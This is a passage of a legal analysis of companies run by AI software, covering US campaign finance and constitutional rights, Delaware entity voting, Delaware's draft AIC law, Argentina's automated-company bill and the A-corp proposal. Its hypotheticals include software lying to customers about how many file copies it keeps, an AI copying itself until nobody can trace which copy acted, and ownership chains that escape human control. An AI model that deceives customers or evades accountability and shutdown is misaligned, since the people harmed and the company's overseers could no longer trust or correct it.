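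Direct contributions are harder for a company with no owners. If an LLC has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the Commission treats it as one, and the federal ban on corporate contributions applies. Otherwise the Commission generally attributes the contribution to the LLC's members, and the LLC must tell the campaign how to divide the amount among them. A memberless LLC has no members to list, so it probably cannot make a lawful contribution under either rule. It could more plausibly give to a super PAC, a committee that spends independently and can accept unlimited amounts from companies.

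Federal law also bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections or directing a company's election spending. Software has no nationality, and a company probably doesn't break this rule just by using a model that a foreign company trained. The risk is greater if the model runs on a foreign developer's servers and the developer can change what the model recommends about candidates.

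Could Congress ban election spending by companies that no human owns or controls? Under *Citizens United*, the government needs a compelling reason to restrict political speech, and the law must be narrow. The government's best precedent for such a ban is *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld the ban on election spending by foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States. The court reasoned that the government may exclude people outside the political community from taking part in democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion.

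American voters might have learned something from those foreign citizens, but their interest as listeners was not enough to protect the speech. A memberless company run by software is arguably even further outside the political community. *Bluman* did not extend to general advocacy about public issues, so a similar law that covered only spending on candidates would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A law that silenced the company on every public question would be much harder to defend.

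### Making the company disclose that software runs it

Suppose a state requires the storage company to say in its advertisements that software makes its decisions. The company could challenge the law, because the First Amendment also protects a company's right to decide what not to say. Its argument would be weaker than against a ban, because the justification based on listeners' interests now favours the state. Customers have an interest in knowing that software makes the company's decisions, as well as in hearing from the company.

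The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer whose advertisements promised "no legal fees" to clients who lost but didn't mention that those clients might still owe costs. The Court held that a state may require factual information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider this lenient test.

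To defend a law requiring the company to disclose that an algorithm controls it, the state would have to explain how leaving this out deceives customers. It could say that people assume a human will deal with a serious complaint. Customers' curiosity alone might not be enough. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state had relied on little more than consumers' wish to know. Some courts have since accepted a wider range of reasons for requiring factual labels.

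The state has stronger support for requiring disclosure in political advertising. The Court said in *Bellotti* that a government may require companies to identify themselves so that people can evaluate their arguments. *Citizens United* upheld a rule that made sponsors of certain television advertisements state who "is responsible for the content of this advertising". Existing rules would reveal the storage company's name but not the role of its software. A new rule could require disclosure of that role too, for much the same reason.

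The Court allows an exception for groups whose members would probably face threats or harassment if the public knew their names. A memberless company has none to protect, although its employees might have a case if the rule exposed them.

Since 2019, a narrower California law has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law covers a program that pretends to be a person in an online conversation, but probably not a printed advertisement from a company that doesn't mention its management.

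A legislature would also have to define what it means for software to run a company. The statement that software runs the company is plainly true if the company has no members, but an owner who sets the goals could call it misleading. The law could instead require the disclosure only if no human had approved the particular advertisement. This rule would be easier to apply, but the company could avoid the disclosure by paying someone to approve everything the software wrote, unless the law also required that person to have the power to refuse.

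## Which other constitutional rights would it have, and which not?

An algorithm-controlled company would probably have the constitutional rights that protect property and fair procedure, but not those that courts reserve for human beings, such as the right against self-incrimination. No state would let it vote for governor or Congress, although a few Delaware towns might let it vote for their councils.

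The Supreme Court decides these questions one right at a time. In a footnote to *Bellotti*, the 1978 case about referendum spending, Powell wrote that companies cannot claim "purely personal" guarantees, which have historically protected only individuals. Whether a guarantee is purely personal depends on its nature, history and purpose.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the law creates companies, which they call fictional persons, but recognises human beings as persons already, with basic rights that rest on facts about their nature. They count due process, freedom of conscience and free speech among these human rights, though American courts already give companies due process and free speech. Software is property, so it is neither kind of person.

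### Due process and equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the abolition of slavery, forbids a state to take any "person's" life, liberty or property without due process of law and guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. LoPucki, like courts for more than a century, cites *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) for the view that the equal protection guarantee covers corporations.

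The Court did not decide the point in its opinion in that case. California let individuals, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their land, and the Southern Pacific refused to pay the tax. The Court ruled for the railroad on the narrow ground that state officials had wrongly included its fences in the valuation. The famous statement appears only in the introductory notes by the court reporter, Bancroft Davis. He wrote that Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers before they began that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the clause covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. Davis, a former railroad president, wrote to Waite to check this, and Waite let him decide whether to mention it.

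The Court gave a reason two years later, in *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, saying that corporations are "merely associations of individuals" with a common purpose. In 1889 it confirmed that due process also protects them.

A memberless company's property would probably keep its constitutional protection, though a state could argue that such a company is not an association of anybody. Charities have no owners either, and courts have protected their property since at least 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College. The college's trustees had no financial stake in it, and Chief Justice John Marshall was concerned with preserving what its donors had wanted. A founder who leaves money and instructions to a company run by software resembles those donors.

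Due process requires a state to give the storage company notice and a chance to respond before fining it or keeping its assets. It also limits punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm it caused. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected a $2 million award to a car buyer who had lost $4,000. The same limit would apply to a jury outraged that software ran the company.

Equal protection would help much less. A state may treat one kind of business worse than another if it has a rational reason, and the cost of supervising companies without managers would probably justify a higher fee.

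### Government taking of its property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court let a Russian corporation seek payment for two ships that American officials had requisitioned during construction. If the government owes compensation to a foreign company, it would be hard to deny it to an American one on the ground that software makes its decisions.

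This right could cover the software too. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that a chemical company had given regulators. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A government that published the storage company's model might therefore have to pay for destroying its secrecy. But the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted knowing the government might disclose them, so a legislature could make disclosure a condition of doing business if it announced the condition beforehand.

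### Is a search of the software a search of the company?

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects companies against unreasonable searches. A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered a company officer to produce a huge range of the company's papers, and the Court found the demand far too broad.

The protection covers buildings as well as papers. The Environmental Protection Agency photographed a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and in 1986 the Court narrowly allowed it. But the Court also said, in a passage LoPucki quotes, that Dow "plainly" had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. An inspector who wanted to enter the storage company's server room would therefore normally need the company's consent or a warrant, though a warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get.

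The Fourth Amendment covers "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The company's servers are its effects, and the files on them are the modern equivalent of papers. If investigators copied the controlling software from those servers, they would be searching the company's property, so a court would not need to decide whether they had also searched something like a mind.

A warrant must describe what the police may take. A warrant for "records of how many copies of customers' files the company kept in March" is specific enough, and the police could look for those records in the logs. It is harder to describe only the relevant part of a model's weights, because nobody can separate the numbers that concern customers' files from the rest. A judge would have to let the police copy the whole model or none of it, and might sensibly require them to show first that the logs were not enough.

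Seizing the servers would be worse for the company than copying them. An ordinary business can still call a lawyer after the police seize its files. But if the police took the only working copy of the storage company's software, the company would have no way to decide to challenge the seizure.

The company has less control over a model it uses through a developer's online service, because investigators can go to the developer. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers had no Fourth Amendment claim over records their bank kept about them. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), however, a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of a businessman's emails, even though his provider stored them. The company's instructions to its model and the model's answers seem closer to emails than to bank records.

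If investigators broke the rules, the company could probably keep the evidence out of a criminal trial. The Supreme Court gave a lumber company that protection in 1920, after federal agents raided its office without authority and took its books.

### Could a court make it hand over its reasoning logs?

Hale also refused to produce the papers because they might incriminate his company. The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to be a witness against himself or herself in a criminal case, but the Court held that a company has no such right. It reasoned that states create companies and grant them privileges, so states must be able to find out whether companies have abused those privileges.

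In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, who ran two small companies more or less alone, argued that handing over their records would incriminate him. The Court ordered him to produce them, by five votes to four, because he held them on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell personally had handed them over. A technician who delivered the storage company's logs would have the same limited protection.

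A court could therefore compel the storage company to produce its reasoning logs, even if they showed that the software had lied to customers about keeping three copies of every file. The company could still object to a demand that was unreasonably broad, as in *Hale*, or that covered confidential advice from its lawyer. Courts have since become more tolerant of broad demands. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects to a grand jury's demand as irrelevant must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the demand will produce anything useful.

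A company run by software would benefit less from the privilege against self-incrimination than one run by human managers. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official had to produce the union's books if he had them, but he could refuse to say where they were because the answer might incriminate him. Human managers can likewise refuse to explain what they were thinking. Software has no privilege of its own, and its logs may record something close to an explanation, though not necessarily an accurate one.

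Prosecutors might also want to ask the software new questions, which would go beyond an ordinary demand for existing records. The company could object that prosecutors had no power to make it create new evidence, but it could not refuse on the ground that the answers would incriminate it.

### Citizenship and privacy

Samuel Paul sold fire insurance in Virginia for New York companies. Virginia required out-of-state insurers to deposit bonds with the state before it would license their agents, and it fined Paul $50 for selling without a licence. The Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is not a citizen for this purpose, though it can be one for deciding which court hears a case. The storage company therefore could not use this clause to demand the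 same treatment in Texas as a Texan. It would have to rely on other rules, chiefly those that stop states from discriminating against interstate trade.

Companies also lack "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act, the statute that lets the public request federal records. After AT&T reported that it might have overcharged a government programme for schools, a trade group representing some of its competitors asked for the investigators' files. AT&T objected that the statute exempts certain records whose release would invade personal privacy. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), a unanimous Court held that "personal" refers to human beings, even though the statute defines "person" to include corporations.

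If the storage company gave its logs to a federal regulator, a competitor could ask to see them. The company would have to argue that they contained trade secrets or confidential business information, which the Act exempts separately.

### Religion depends on the owners

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Green family, who owned a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. The Supreme Court ruled for them under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 statute that limits the federal government. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment gave their company the same right, although the case is sometimes described as having given companies religious freedom.

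Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the purpose of extending rights to companies is to protect the people connected with them. Without the people who own, run and work for them, he added, corporations "cannot do anything at all". An algorithm-controlled company could operate with almost no such people, but their absence would weaken its claim to these rights. If nobody who owned or ran it held a religious belief, a court following Alito's reasoning would have nobody's religion to protect.

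The storage company would have a reasonable claim if a devout owner had told its software to do no business on the Sabbath and a federal rule required otherwise, because the software would only be carrying out the owner's belief. A court might also respect a departed founder's religious instructions, as it would those of a religious charity, but *Hobby Lobby* concerned living owners. The company's claim would be no stronger if the software began to write about God without being told to.

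### Companies that vote in Delaware

On 19 June 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, asked its voters for permission to borrow $27.6 million, mostly for water works and a park. The city's charter let property owners vote in such referendums, and a developer voted 31 times (Shannon, 2019, *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*). The developer could do this because a manager who controlled 31 LLCs, each with its own parcel of land, had one vote per company (*Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections*, 2019).

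The 31 votes did not change the result. Every question passed by at least two to one, according to Delaware Public Media's *Newark bond debt referendum passes easily*. A stormwater project, the closest thing to a controversial item, won by 1,792 votes to 405. The council still asked the state to change the charter, and the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019) ended voting by artificial entities in the city's borrowing referendums.

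Other Delaware towns also let entities vote in council elections, though counts of these towns differ because their charters differ. Virginia Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights* names Fenwick Island, Henlopen Acres and Dagsboro. Spotlight Delaware (2025) adds Bethel and Dewey Beach, and Delaware House GOP (2026) says about a dozen towns let non-resident owners vote, including companies and trusts. The League of Women Voters of Delaware (2019) found some charters too vague to interpret. A company run by software may not be able to vote in Dewey Beach, because the charter clause that a Delaware judge quoted covers only people who have put their property into a trust they set up and manage themselves.

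Fenwick Island has the clearest rules and is the subject of the only current lawsuit. Its charter, which Judge Craig Karsnitz quotes in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (2026), has allowed "artificial entities" to vote since 2008 if they own property in the town. The entity must be from Delaware. It votes through a notarised power of attorney, and the person who casts the ballot must be an adult American citizen.

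The storage company could meet those conditions if it were a Delaware LLC and bought a cottage there. Its algorithm would choose the candidates, and a hired citizen would mark the ballot. ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) argues that such a vote belongs to the entity, because the person in the booth has a legal duty to act for it. On that view, requiring a human voter does little to keep software out. But a secret ballot would prevent the company from checking whether the citizen had followed its instructions.

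Under the charter, an entity with two properties has only one vote. But ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026) points out that the charter does not limit how many entities can vote through the same property, or set a minimum share that each must own. On that reading, ten subsidiaries that each owned a tenth of the cottage would have ten votes. That could matter in a small town. In the 2024 election, 109 entities cast about 23% of the ballots, which was more than the margin between winners and losers.

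There is no sign that anyone has used the rule in this way. Mayor Natalie Magdeburger told WHYY that the vast majority of property-owning entities are family or marital trusts holding homes, and Karsnitz also found that most of the registered entities were trusts.

The ACLU sued in December 2025, arguing that votes by entities dilute those of humans and so violate the Delaware constitution's promise of "free and equal" elections. Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026, reasoning that nobody had stopped any human from voting and that each ballot counted the same. He acknowledged that the idea of a small town controlled by large corporations "or even HAL", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was frightening, but thought legislators should decide the policy.

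His reasoning is sound if equality means that every registered voter has one vote. It is less convincing on who should be able to register, because one person can form ten LLCs. The campaign group Free Speech For People argues in a brief (2026) that the town's rule also violates the federal Constitution.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 430* (2026) would amend the state constitution so that "only natural persons" could vote in any Delaware election. It passed on 30 June, but the next General Assembly must pass it again before it takes effect, and the ACLU of Delaware has warned that this may not happen before June 2028. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the ACLU's appeal in September and paused the case on 13 November to give legislators time to consider the amendment. Fenwick Island cancelled its August 2026 election because it had too few candidates. If it holds one in August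 2027 before the court or the legislature acts, the entities on its register will be able to vote.

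## How would proposed laws grant or withhold these powers?

Delaware's draft bill would let software openly manage a new kind of company, but would require an owner with money at stake. Argentina's proposal would change less than its publicity suggests. State laws that deny AI legal personhood hardly affect an ordinary company run by software, because the software does not need to be a legal person when the company already is one.

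### The Delaware draft

A Delaware committee that studies business uses of AI proposed the bill in June 2026. According to Markovic, it has cleared a subcommittee. Nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly by 19 November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax.

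The 2 June text of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. Only a Delaware entity that a state committee had admitted to the trial could form an AIC, so a human founder would need an ordinary company first. Each test could last up to 24 months. The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

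Section 81-204 of the proposed law would let an AIC sue, be sued and do whatever is necessary or convenient for its business, but only within its "statement of purpose", a fairly detailed description that goes on the public record. That general power covers property and contracts, although the section does not list them. Section 81-203 excludes banking, so an AIC could keep money in an account but could not take deposits. These powers are narrower than those described by the law's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC can do "anything that a company can do".

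The statement of purpose could matter a good deal to suppliers. An ordinary Delaware corporation's contract is not invalid merely because the corporation exceeded its powers. The AIC draft has no such rule, and section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings. If an AIC formed to store data bought a truckload of onions, the seller might have trouble enforcing the contract, because it would be treated as knowing that the purchase was outside the company's purpose. The seller would not be treated as knowing about a spending limit in the operating agreement unless it had received a copy.

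The draft may restrict customers even more tightly. Section 8007 lets a participant test its product only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, these provisions would let an AIC sell storage to a law firm but not to an individual. The drafters may not have intended this, since they also require the AIC to tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

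### Software as a legal agent

Under section 81-301, an AI agent manages the AIC's business and "is an agent of the AIC". The Restatement does not allow software to be a legal agent, but this section would make it one by statute. Ordinary agency rules would then apply to the program itself, so a supplier would not have to argue about whether an operating agreement had adopted the program's output. The software must make autonomous decisions without routine human supervision, so a simple escrow program might not qualify. The software must also document every action in a signed record.

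The operating agreement binds the software as well as the company. A human manager who broke such an agreement might owe the company damages, but software has nothing to pay with. The duty is therefore useful mainly as a standard for judging whether the company or its owner did something wrong.

The draft deals with several practical weaknesses of an LLC that software controls:

| Problem in an ordinary LLC | Rule for an AIC |
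|---|---|
| The last member leaves | The company dissolves |
| The developer withdraws the model | The member runs the company and must designate new software within 30 days |
| Retraining raises doubts about whether it is still the same system | The member may change the system, but must amend the operating agreement if its summary of the system becomes incorrect |
| Nobody reads the registered agent's messages | The registered agent forwards legal papers to the company and to a human whom the member has named |
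| Software cannot swear that a state filing is accurate | The member, or someone the member authorises, signs it |

An AIC must have exactly one member at all times, so neither Bayern's memberless company nor a company with thousands of members who never agree could take this form.

### What the company is presumed to know

Section 81-103 presumes that an AIC knows any fact its AI "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. This would make a case like Quoine much easier to decide. In that case, B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. A capable model could work out that such a price was a mistake, so the law would presume that the company knew, even if the model had never done so.

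The presumption is very broad for a model trained on a large share of all published work. The company might be presumed to know of an obscure patent, or of a safety warning in a journal that no human manager would have read. The word "presumption" suggests that the company can rebut it, but the draft does not explain how.

The same section presumes that the AI intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. If the software told customers that it kept three copies of every file when it kept only one, they would no longer have to search its logs for evidence of intent. The law would also presume that the software intended the battery fire, because fire is a foreseeable result of running batteries beyond their limit. This presumption could turn a careless accident into an intentional wrong, and liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the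 insured intended.

Prosecutors probably could not use this presumption to prove a crime. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Due process requires the prosecution to prove intent, and companies have due process rights too.

### The member's money

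The member of an AIC must put in enough cash at the start and, under section 81-402, add more whenever the company needs it to stay "adequately capitalized". This means, among other things, that the company's assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum sum set by the Secretary of State.

Suppose that minimum is $250,000, the AIC has $500,000, and a court orders it to pay $2 million for the fire. To meet the test again, the company would need more than $1.75 million from its member, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce the member's duty to contribute. On that reading, the member would pay for most of the fire. But section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Zeberkiewicz described the liability shield as the reason to join the sandbox, which suggests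 the drafters did not expect members to cover every judgment.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the liability shield as having exceptions for failing to capitalise the company and for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. Both writers support the proposal. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The proposal's text also makes a member liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its purpose. Its definition of a "willful" violation includes one that the violator should have recognised as unlawful but didn't.

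If the AIC has too little capital, the member loses its protection against arguments that the AIC was its legal agent or merely its instrument. The claimant would still have to prove one of these arguments, so the member does not automatically become liable for everything.

### Who decides to sue?

Section 81-702 lets only the member "initiate and maintain an action in the name of the AIC". If the storage company were an AIC and its software determined that the wholesaler owed $100,000 for missing drives, only the member could sue on the company's behalf. Yet Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits as well as defend them.

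The section does not stop the software from directing the company's defence, so both accounts are at least partly right. The drafters may have meant something else, such as letting a member sue when the AI fails to, as members of ordinary LLCs sometimes can. If so, the word "only" is a mistake. If legislators keep the word, an AIC would have less control over its own lawsuits than an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement leaves every decision to software.

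### What the other side learns

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must name its member and give its registration number. It must explain that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and that the member has some protection from liability. It must also disclose that any dispute over the transaction goes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a court without juries that specialises in business cases.

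The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC", and its certificate must state that an AI agent manages it, but the list in section 8008 does not include a plain statement that software runs the company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that counterparties will know they are dealing with an autonomous entity, but that depends on whether they recognise the abbreviation or look up the certificate. The owner of a neighbouring business that burned down would have had no notice, because they were not a counterparty.

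The certificate must also name the member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate does not have to do. But the member can itself be an LLC, so the public record might name only another company whose owners are undisclosed. The sandbox committee could ask who those owners are, but Quinn notes that many of the records the committee receives would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act.

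### Could one AIC own another through an LLC?

Section 81-201 provides that an AIC "may not be the member of an AIC". This seems intended to prevent the chains of companies that LoPucki and Bayern describe. But the draft does not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC if that fits the AIC's statement of purpose, and it expressly lets a Delaware LLC be the member of an AIC. The storage company could therefore form an LLC, and that LLC could apply to form a second AIC.

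The need for sandbox approval makes this plan harder but not impossible. The second AIC would need its own application, with proof of capital, disclosures about key personnel and a human point of contact. The application form does not have to include a question about who owns the applicant. But the committee can request more information, attach conditions or refuse the application, and nobody can appeal a refusal to a court. The committee's ten voting members include the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, who would probably notice that an applicant had no humans behind it.

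The greater risk comes after approval, because the draft regulates the sale of an AIC but not the sale of the company that owns it. A founder could use an LLC to obtain permission and form an AIC, then transfer the LLC to that AIC. Each company would then own the other, much like Bayern's pair. The member's duty to add capital would become worthless, because the only money behind the AIC would be its own. The Sandbox Administrator could order the AIC dissolved for conduct contrary to public policy, but would first have to learn of the transfer.

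Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that the state wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the tests go well. No committee would then check applicants, and legislators would need to extend the ban to indirect ownership.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent a new company law to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026. It became known abroad as a plan for "non-human" companies. An agency report in ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI and cites experts who fear the country will become a laboratory of impunity.

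The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's preliminary draft from May, *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest. Article 14 covers a company that runs its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its founding document and add "Automatizada" to its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

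Article 14 gives the software no rights and does not appoint it to any office. Under article 1, a company still begins with one or more persons who commit to contribute something to it. El Cronista explains that existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, who may be humans or legal persons that humans represent. A company could easily lose the new label. For example, the storage company would no longer fit the definition if it needed a technician to keep its servers running, although it could continue as an ordinary company.

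The ownership rules are looser than Delaware's. Article 24 lets companies own other companies, even when both are one-owner companies, and makes no exception for automated ones. Article 3 gives some protection against abuse by letting a court look past a company to the people who control it without proof that they intended fraud.

Daniel Vítolo, who used to head the country's company regulator, also said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that there was more in the media than in the project itself. He would go further than the government and give AI legal personality to regulate it.

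Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The bill then stalled until a Senate committee took it up again in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month the government decided to revise it, mainly the part on automated companies. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) attributes this decision to several weeks of objections. The bill had not become law by late September. A separate proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies but combine them with human responsibility and the identification of their real owners.

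### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AIs, as a way to identify which AI caused a given harm. They imagine someone who lets an AI system speed up a slow internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other models, and the connection ends up running through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of those systems no longer exist and nobody can establish which one approved the change.

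An A-corp could own property, make contracts and sue, like an AIC. The main difference is that the law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid digital signature. The human owner would give a managing AI a secret cryptographic key, and each signature would have to be made with that key or with a more limited token issued by the managing AI. One copy of the software might have a token that allows purchases of up to $100, while another copy's token might only allow it to read network settings.

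A public registry would let other businesses check these signatures and limits within moments. If an algorithm with a $50,000 limit placed a $300,000 order, the supplier's system would reject it, which would avoid the disputes over apparent authority that ordinary operating agreements create.

In return, the company could not argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its role, because the law would recognise only the signature. A thief who copied the main key could presumably bind the company too, whereas a forged signature does not normally bind an ordinary company. The registry would need a quick way to cancel stolen keys and a rule for transactions made before anyone noticed the theft.

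Every A-corp would have identifiable human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land in many places. That would exclude memberless companies and the circular ownership that Delaware's draft leaves possible. Owners would have limited liability by default, although Arbel and colleagues are open to changing this if experience shows that owners need stronger incentives.

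Delaware's new form would be optional for companies. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps when they deal with the public. They expect many suppliers to insist on an A-corp even without such a law, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car can't choose whom to deal with. An agent could also give a false identity to avoid responsibility.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

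Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, as well as to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants and several other things. Part of the purpose was to stop campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals.

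None of these laws stops software from running a company. If the storage company bought a building in Boise, the buyer would be an LLC, which Idaho already recognises as a legal person. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations. Markovic counts at least four states that prohibit AI personhood and also concludes that the bans do not cover an ordinary company run by software.

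The argument that a company with no people in it is just an AI under another name is weak, because the company keeps its property and debts if it replaces the program. Utah's law gives the argument the most support, because it bars officials from recognising AI personhood as well as granting it. A Delaware AIC might have slightly more trouble in Utah, because the Delaware draft defines "person" to include an AI agent that manages an AIC. A Utah court could avoid the problem by treating the software as the company's tool.

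A bill restricting who may manage a company would be more effective. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role. A Missouri bill from the same year had similar terms. The property ban would change nothing, since the company owns the property. The management ban might stop the storage company. Its founder would argue that the software holds no position and that the LLC only adopts its output, but a court would probably find that the software serves in a "similar role".

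A founder could also avoid Ohio's rule by forming the company in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who runs it. To reach companies from other states, Ohio would have to make human management a condition of doing business in the state. Hoel and Aguirre want a similar rule requiring an identifiable human to control every company that a jurisdiction charters or allows to operate.

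### Can a state simply leave a power out?

States create companies, so perhaps they can decide what companies may do. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in the Dartmouth College case that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it and those incidental to its existence. The decision also limited the states, because it treated the college's charter as a contract that New Hampshire could not later rewrite. States responded by writing a right to amend into their company laws. Section 81-901 of the Delaware draft reserves this right over AICs, so the state could remove a power from those that already exist.

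The argument is strong for an ordinary power such as owning land. In 1932 North Dakota's voters banned corporations from farming and gave them ten years to sell farmland they did not need for their business. A Minnesota hospital that had acquired such land challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945). By the same reasoning, a state could probably forbid companies run by software from owning farmland, and perhaps from owning other companies.

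A state law granting or withholding these powers must not favour local businesses. A federal appeals court struck down Nebraska's ban on corporate farming in 2006 because it discriminated against people from other states. A law allowing only state residents' software-run companies to hold land would have the same problem.

The power to spend on politics is much harder to withhold, because a constitutional right protects such spending. A campaign in Montana drafted a measure for the 2026 ballot that would exclude election spending from the powers of companies, including those from other states. The campaign argues that *Citizens United* protects a company's use of a power it has, so the First Amendment would not protect election spending by a company that lacks the power to do it. In January 2026 Montana's Supreme Court blocked a version written as a constitutional amendment because it combined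 several changes, and the campaign turned to an ordinary statute. Hawaii's legislature took up a similar bill the same year.

The present Supreme Court would be unlikely to accept this argument for ordinary companies. The majority in *Citizens United* wrote that a state cannot make companies give up First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages of the corporate form. In 2012, without hearing argument, the Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending. Withholding the power to spend on elections would have the same effect as that ban. If states could limit speech this way, they could also create companies that lacked the power to object to an unreasonable search.

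A state would have a better case with a new form such as the AIC. The state would not be taking a power away from anyone, and a founder who wanted to campaign could use an ordinary company. The AIC's member could also buy the same advertisement in its own name. But in *Citizens United* the Court ruled that letting a corporation speak through a separate political committee was not enough, so a member's freedom to speak might not be enough either. The draft does not mention politics, so an AIC formed to store data could argue that opposing a tax on data centres is "convenient" for its business.

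### Can a state switch a company off?

Some AI safety researchers oppose rights for AI because those rights might make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that this problem does not arise for companies, because a state creates a company by registering it and can also dissolve it. In their view, an AI-run company therefore already has an off-switch, and a hard question would arise only if the law recognised an AI as a natural person, with rights that no state can revoke.

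This claim is right about legislatures but overstates what officials can do. Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse of its powers, but has to prove the abuse. New York's Attorney General sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its leaders' alleged misuse of money. A judge dismissed the request for dissolution in 2022, partly because dissolving the organisation could harm its members' rights to speak and associate. A company without members could not rely on that argument, so a court might be more willing to dissolve it.

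Dissolution is also slow. A dissolved company normally continues long enough to sell its property, pay its debts and finish its lawsuits. Under the Delaware draft, an AIC could keep trading for a reasonable time if that would preserve the value of its assets. However, its member, not the software, would have to wind it up.

Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Dissolving a company does neither to its software. The Delaware draft separately requires each applicant to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its AI agent when the test ends or the state revokes its permission. An ordinary LLC does not have to swear to this.

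## How much do these powers add to what an AI system can do without them?

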